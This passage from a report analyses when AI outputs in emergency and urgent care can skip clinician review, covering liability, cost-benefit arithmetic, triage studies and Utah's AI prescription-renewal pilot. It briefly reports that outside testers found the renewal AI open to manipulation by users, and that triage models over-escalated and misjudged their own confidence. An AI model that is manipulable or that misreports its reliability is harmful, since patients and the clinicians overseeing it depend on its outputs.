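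This gives doctors a legal reason to follow an alert even when they think it is false. For example, an emergency doctor might order a scan the patient doesn't need because a record of the rejected alert could look damaging later. The result also gives hospitals a reason to keep good figures on false alarms. If nine in ten of a tool's alerts are wrong, a jury that knows this can better understand why a careful doctor dismissed one.

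Participants in both experiments judged short written cases with no real patient or defendant. Real jurors hear from opposing experts and discuss the case before deciding, and most claims never reach a jury. The studies are therefore better evidence about the direction in which AI advice can influence blame than about how often doctors will lose cases.

### Responsibility without control

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* draws on accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where investigators and the public often focused on the nearest human operator.

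An emergency doctor who reviews AI drafts can end up in the same position. The developer chose the model and the hospital chose how many drafts the doctor would receive, but only the doctor's name appears on the discharge letter. If the letter contains an error, the hospital and developer can blame it on the doctor's carelessness, even if the doctor had only 30 seconds to read it. Gaube and colleagues' phrase "illusion of control" fits this arrangement well.

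There is also a strong case for making a single clinician accountable. A patient who reacts badly to a drug needs to be able to call someone with the authority to change the treatment. If everyone involved shared responsibility, the hospital and the developer might each assume that the other was watching for errors. A named doctor also has a personal reason to read the AI's draft. On one view, the physician remains responsible for an AI-drafted note, but the department must provide a review process fast enough for emergency medicine and strict enough to catch important errors.

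That condition answers much of the objection. One clinician can be accountable for the patient's care without being the only party liable for every failure. It is fair to blame a doctor who had the evidence and enough time but signed without looking. The hospital deserves most of the blame if it gave the doctor more drafts than anyone could read. If the developer knew that an update had made the system confuse two drug names and told nobody, even a well-supported reviewer may have had little chance of preventing the harm.

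A hospital can reduce disputes over liability by agreeing terms with the supplier before launch. The contract can require the supplier to disclose known errors, announce model changes in advance and share the records needed to investigate an incident. It can also specify who pays if both are at fault. Hospitals should be wary of a contract that treats the clinician's review as the safeguard against every defect, particularly if the supplier won't disclose how often reviewers catch its tool's errors. Such a clause may determine how the hospital and supplier divide the cost, but under the new EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to escape its liability to an injured patient.

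## Can some outputs go without individual review?

If a department's AI tools produce more than its clinicians can read, some outputs already go without proper review. The department could instead choose which outputs to exempt from individual review. Doctors disagree about whether any decision that matters to a patient's health should be exempt.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that clinicians must make treatment decisions themselves, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI now matches or beats doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that choice has no single correct answer. Trial results and guidelines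 also fit some patients badly.

Suppose an 84-year-old woman has pneumonia and the guideline favours admitting her, but her husband has dementia and can't be left alone. A doctor might reasonably send her home with tablets and phone her the next morning. If she gets worse, the doctor has to answer for that choice. Parsons and Rodman think a clinician in this position weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

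EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99 percent of doctors in a survey by Sermo, a physician network, wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. In Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. These opinions show that doctors would resist autonomous AI, but they are not evidence about how safe it would be.

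Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it, which a doctor with 30 seconds for each draft does not do. Their argument therefore gives little support for requiring a doctor to sign every output. It supports individual review much more strongly for decisions that depend on a patient's goals and circumstances than for software that repeats an instruction the doctor has already given.

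### Software that acts within a clinician's limits

A clinician can also decide once and let software apply the decision many times. Rajiva Gupta, writing in the Hindustan Times, sees this kind of limited autonomy as the model for the near future. His example is UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, it uses a language model to collect information from them by voice or chat. The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 and classifies it as a drug dose calculator.

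The agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that the clinician's settings tightly limit what the software can do. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target, the rule for adjusting the dose, and how the app should respond to non-emergency high or low blood sugar. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms, and the software calculates the dose using the clinician's settings. The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same readings and settings always give the same dose.

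The clinician reviews the rule, and nobody has to approve each dose. Errors in the settings or the readings can then make doses unsafe. If a clinician enters a maximum of 60 units instead of 16, the app could keep raising the dose past the intended limit. If the language model records a glucose reading of 50 as 150, the software will correctly calculate the dose for 150, but insulin could be dangerous for a patient whose blood sugar is already low.

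UpDoc's clearance provides little evidence of how often such errors happen. The FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". The agency found UpDoc substantially equivalent to an older insulin product, d-Nav, and relied on software documentation and usability tests with patients and clinicians. It also approved a plan for future changes, such as a higher maximum dose that clinicians can set, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic.

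The closest equivalent to UpDoc's task in urgent care is a standing protocol, such as one that lets a nurse give a feverish child a weight-based dose of paracetamol. Software could calculate that dose within limits a doctor has set. Triage and diagnosis are much less similar. UpDoc's patients have a known disease, and repeated readings show whether the last adjustment worked. A triage tool has to assess an unknown illness, and a patient wrongly sent home may not come back in time.

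### When review itself does harm

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, the investor Vinod Khosla and colleagues argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also argue that once AI is consistently better than people at a task, having a person correct it is likely to make the results worse. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and doctors lose skills they no longer practise. According to epocrates, they anticipate autonomous AI in some clinical work by 2030.

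There is evidence that some outputs can go without individual review. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study made more errors with the model's help than the model made alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points to similar results on complex reasoning tasks, but adds that such studies don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. Hindustan Times describes an autonomous system called MIRA that reached the right diagnosis in 87.8 percent of 311 simulated cases, compared with 78.1 percent for physicians.

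Waiting for a clinician can harm patients too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medication as prescribed. It argues that any safety analysis must count the harm that easier access would prevent. Many of those patients presumably had a prescription and didn't take the drug, so faster renewals could prevent only some of the deaths. The harm from delay is more direct in an emergency department, where minutes may matter in treating a heart attack.

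The *JAMA* argument is weak where it infers better care from better answers. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji replies that medicine has often improved what it measures without helping patients, and cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons of AI with physicians use simulated or written cases and do not establish safety in real care. EMARKETER points out that Khosla and the head of a health technology company co-wrote the *JAMA* article. Their financial interest is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

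### A rule for when review pays

Much of this disagreement is about the sizes of a few quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *H* the harm done by an error that reaches the patient, and *h* the harm done by a false override. As before, *d* is the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate. Let *c* be the harm from the delay and from taking up the reviewer's time, measured in the same units as *H* and *h*.

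Without review, the expected harm from an output is *p* × *H*. With review, adding harm and cost to the earlier formula for errors after review gives:

expected harm with review = *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *h* + *c*

Review reduces harm if this total is less than *p* × *H*. Subtracting *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H* from both sides gives the rule:

review when *p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *h* + *c*

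For example, let *d* = 0.6, *H* = 100, *f* = 0.02, *h* = 20 and *c* = 0.5. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong, review prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2 units of harm per output and causes 0.98 × 0.02 × 20 + 0.5 ≈ 0.89 units, so it is worth doing. If only 1 percent are wrong, review prevents 0.6 units and causes about 0.90, so it does more harm than good.

The break-even error rate is (*f* × *h* + *c*) / (*d* × *H* + *f* × *h*), or about 1.5 percent with these numbers. It is very sensitive to some of them.

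| Change to the example | Review pays if more than this share of outputs is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| Each error does ten times the harm (*H* = 1,000) | 0.15% |
| Reviewers catch half as many errors (*d* = 0.3) | 3.0% |
| Time and delay cost ten times as much (*c* = 5) | 8.9% |
| Review is free and instant (*c* = 0) | 0.7% |

The last row supports Emanuel and colleagues in principle. If a model is wrong less than 0.7 percent of the time, even free and instant review adds harm in this example. But when errors are as serious as a missed heart attack, review is worthwhile if the model is wrong more than about 0.15 percent of the time (once in 670 outputs).

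Catch rates matter just as much, and they may be low in practice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at 16 Kenyan clinics in which an AI tool gave harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of visits. Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully or partly in 59 percent of those cases, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. If *d* is about 0.4, the break-even rate in the example rises from 1.5 to 2.2 percent. Review would still be worthwhile at these clinics, because their 7.8 percent rate of harmful recommendations is far above the break-even rate.

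The rule can't settle the dispute with Parsons and Rodman because it requires an error rate. If the right treatment depends on what the patient wants, nobody can count the model's errors without knowing the patient's wishes. The rule works better for outputs with a checkable answer, such as a dose or which side of the body a fracture is on.

### Choosing which outputs a clinician sees

Selective review applies the rule to each output instead of to the whole tool. The simplest version sends an output to a clinician if the model's stated confidence falls below a threshold. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary care system in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3 percent of cases above the threshold and 87.0 percent of those below it. The threshold removed 82.1 percent of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the true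 diagnosis.

This is encouraging, but the researchers had already limited the study to patients with a single problem and a fairly definite diagnosis. The threshold also has to leave enough cases for the tool to be useful. In a study of virtual urgent care described in Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation in 21 percent of cases, even though most involved simple respiratory or urinary complaints.

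Developers can also train a model to defer, or hand a case to a clinician, when the clinician is likely to do better. They train it on past cases that include both the correct answer and the clinician's answer, and penalise it for answering wrongly itself or for deferring when the clinician was wrong. The model can then learn which cases clinicians tend to get right as well as which ones it tends to get wrong.

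Suppose a model correctly assesses 70 percent of blurry rash photographs and 90 percent of chest pain histories, while doctors correctly assess 60 percent of the photographs and 97 percent of the histories. A confidence threshold of 80 percent would send the rash cases to a doctor and leave the chest pain cases to the model. A model trained to defer would do the opposite, which would be more accurate, but the patients with rashes need a clearer photograph or an examination.

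This kind of training depends on which doctors supplied the past answers. A model trained on specialists' daytime decisions may hand a case at 3 a.m. to a junior doctor who is less likely than the model to get it right. It may also hand over too many cases at once unless the department's rule accounts for the doctors' workload.

### How poor calibration breaks the rule

A department can only estimate the chance that an output is wrong. The estimate often comes from the model itself, and it can be least accurate for the patients who most need review. Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When researchers cut the information to 20 percent of a complete history, the share of cases in which a model indicated that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2 to 13.8 percent.

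In an invented example, a model estimates a 1 percent chance of error for each of 10,000 outputs. For the 8,000 patients with full histories, the true rate is 0.5 percent, which gives 40 errors. For the 2,000 with sparse histories, it is 5 percent, which gives 100 errors. With the same values as before, following the rule means reviewing nothing. The table shows the total harm under four policies, including the cost of review.

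| Policy | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Review nothing | 14,000 |
| Review everything | 14,544 |
| Review the 2,000 sparse histories | 9,760 |
| Review 2,000 of the full histories | 15,196 |

Reviewing a fifth of the outputs cuts total harm by 30 percent if the department chooses the right fifth, but choosing the wrong fifth is worse than reviewing nothing. Auditing the overall error rate wouldn't reveal the problem, because that rate is 1.4 percent, just below the break-even rate. The department would have to audit outputs for patients with sparse histories separately. It could also send these patients' cases to a clinician automatically whenever a key fact is missing, such as how suddenly a headache began, regardless of the model's confidence level.

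### When two models agree

Agreement between two models is another possible signal that an output can skip review. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, tested it on 300 messages patients had posted to an online medical service. Each model chose one of four levels of care. The system accepted the level if both models chose the same one, and otherwise sent the message to a human. The table shows the range of results across five pairs of models.

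| Level both models chose | How often it was right |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% |
| Routine visit | 54–63% |
| Clinician review within 24 to 48 hours | 24–27% |
| Emergency care | 45–56% |

Agreement between models was fairly reliable for self-care but wrong about three times in four for urgent review. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B agreed on urgent review for 66 messages and were correct on 17. At most 16 of the other 49 could have been emergencies, because the whole set contained only 26 and the pair had correctly identified ten. At least 33 therefore needed less urgent care than the models chose. The models had instructions to choose the more urgent level when in doubt, which probably explains some of these overcautious errors.

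The self-care errors are fewer, but they are all in the dangerous direction of too little care, because self-care is the lowest level. The error rate ranged from 1 in 47 (2.1 percent) for the best pair to 7 in 75 (9.3 percent) for the worst. Both rates are above the example's break-even rate of 1.5 percent, so under the rule these messages would still need review. If the errors were mild, such as missing the need for a routine appointment, *H* might be 10 instead of 100. The break-even rate would then be about 14 percent, and self-care messages could skip review.

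None of the four leading models rated an emergency as self-care or a routine visit. But there were only 26 emergencies, so the true rate of this error for any one model could be as high as about 11 percent.

The models disagreed on 32 to 43 percent of messages, which is a lot for clinicians to review. Even if clinicians had resolved every disagreement correctly, 25 to 30 percent of the final labels would still have been wrong, because nobody checked the labels on which the models agreed.

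The exact figures deserve caution because two researchers made the answer key by revising labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no clinician checked it. Most of the models tested were also small, and newer ones may do better. Zhou and Li suggest testing automatic acceptance only for self-care labels, with audits, and keeping human review for urgent and emergency labels.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

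Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI act without a doctor's approval. In October 2025, the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and sells video visits with physicians. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company's AI renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a drug or change a treatment plan. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules, but patients keep their right to sue.

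The policy office's memorandum of May 2026 describes a list of about 190 drugs that excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that physicians were to check the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the AI would handle that class on its own.

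About three months after launch, the pilot was still in the first phase, according to the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, and outside testers had found possible weaknesses in how the system responds to users who try to manipulate it.

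TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months. Per 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Passed the case to a physician (280) | 193 | 87 thought it too cautious |

The 65 cases may not be errors, since a laboratory result might have confirmed that the renewal was safe. The physicians judged each case from the information the AI had collected, so the 655 agreements don't prove safety.

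Reviewing 250 prescriptions also gives only weak evidence against rare errors. If physicians found no dangerous error in 250, the true rate could still be about 1.2 percent, or 2 percent if they catch only 60 percent of such errors. A class may contain several drugs, and some could make up only a few of the 250.

The state's medical licensing board objected in a letter of 20 April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026), complaining that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a prescription renewal requires a fresh look at doses, side effects and drug interactions, as TechTarget reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state stressed in that reply that physicians were still reviewing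 every recommendation.

The May memorandum then proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. The AI would also have to ask about bleeding, new drugs and planned procedures before renewing certain blood thinners, and send the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. These changes suggest that the original list was too broad, and that outside clinicians can find problems even when no incidents have been reported.

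Federal law still applies, but the US government has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Utah's programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

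### What would justify less review in urgent care

Utah's results apply poorly to urgent care. A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen, while an urgent visit usually starts with a new problem. The policy office itself warns against treating the two as interchangeable. Emergency clinicians can examine the patient and measure vital signs, whereas long-term treatment depends more on past records. Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent telehealth visits, but this was the company's own study and did not measure whether patients recovered.

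The best candidates for skipping review in urgent care are outputs that direct a patient to faster help. Suppose a chatbot is about to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and this advice is right only half the time. An unnecessary trip might count as 5 units of harm, wrongly cancelling a necessary one as 1,000, and the delay for review as 10. If review catches 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 2% of right ones, as before, it would prevent 0.5 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.5 units of harm and cause 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 10 = 20. The chatbot should therefore give the advice immediately. While the ambulance is on its way, a clinician can still check the advice, as Zhou and Li recommend for emergency labels.

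A department would need much stronger evidence to let reassuring advice go out without individual review. If a wrong "stay at home" does 1,000 units of harm, the break-even error rate is about 0.15 percent in the original example. To show that its rate was below that, the department would need about 2,000 consecutive cases without a dangerous error. It would also have to find out what happened to those patients, including any who went to another hospital.

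The test cases must include the patients that existing studies tend to leave out. Sivanathan and colleagues want developers to test models with incomplete histories, and to count a missed dangerous illness far more heavily than a false alarm, before claiming that a system can work alone. For urgent care, that means including people who play down their symptoms, have several problems at once or do not speak the clinic's language well.

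The department also needs to know how well its current review works. If reviewers catch few errors and delay care, removing the review may lose little, but improving it could be better than removing it. A randomised trial could compare reviewed and unreviewed outputs for one narrow, low-risk use, with staff ready to step in. If 2 percent of patients normally do badly, the trial would need about 25,000 patients to rule out an increase of half a percentage point with 80 percent power, assuming review makes no difference.

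Few departments could run such a trial alone, so several would have to run it together, using the same tool and rules. After the trial, each should keep auditing a random sample of the unreviewed outputs and restore full review if serious errors become more common. If the supplier replaces the model, clinicians should return to reviewing every output until there is enough evidence for the new version.
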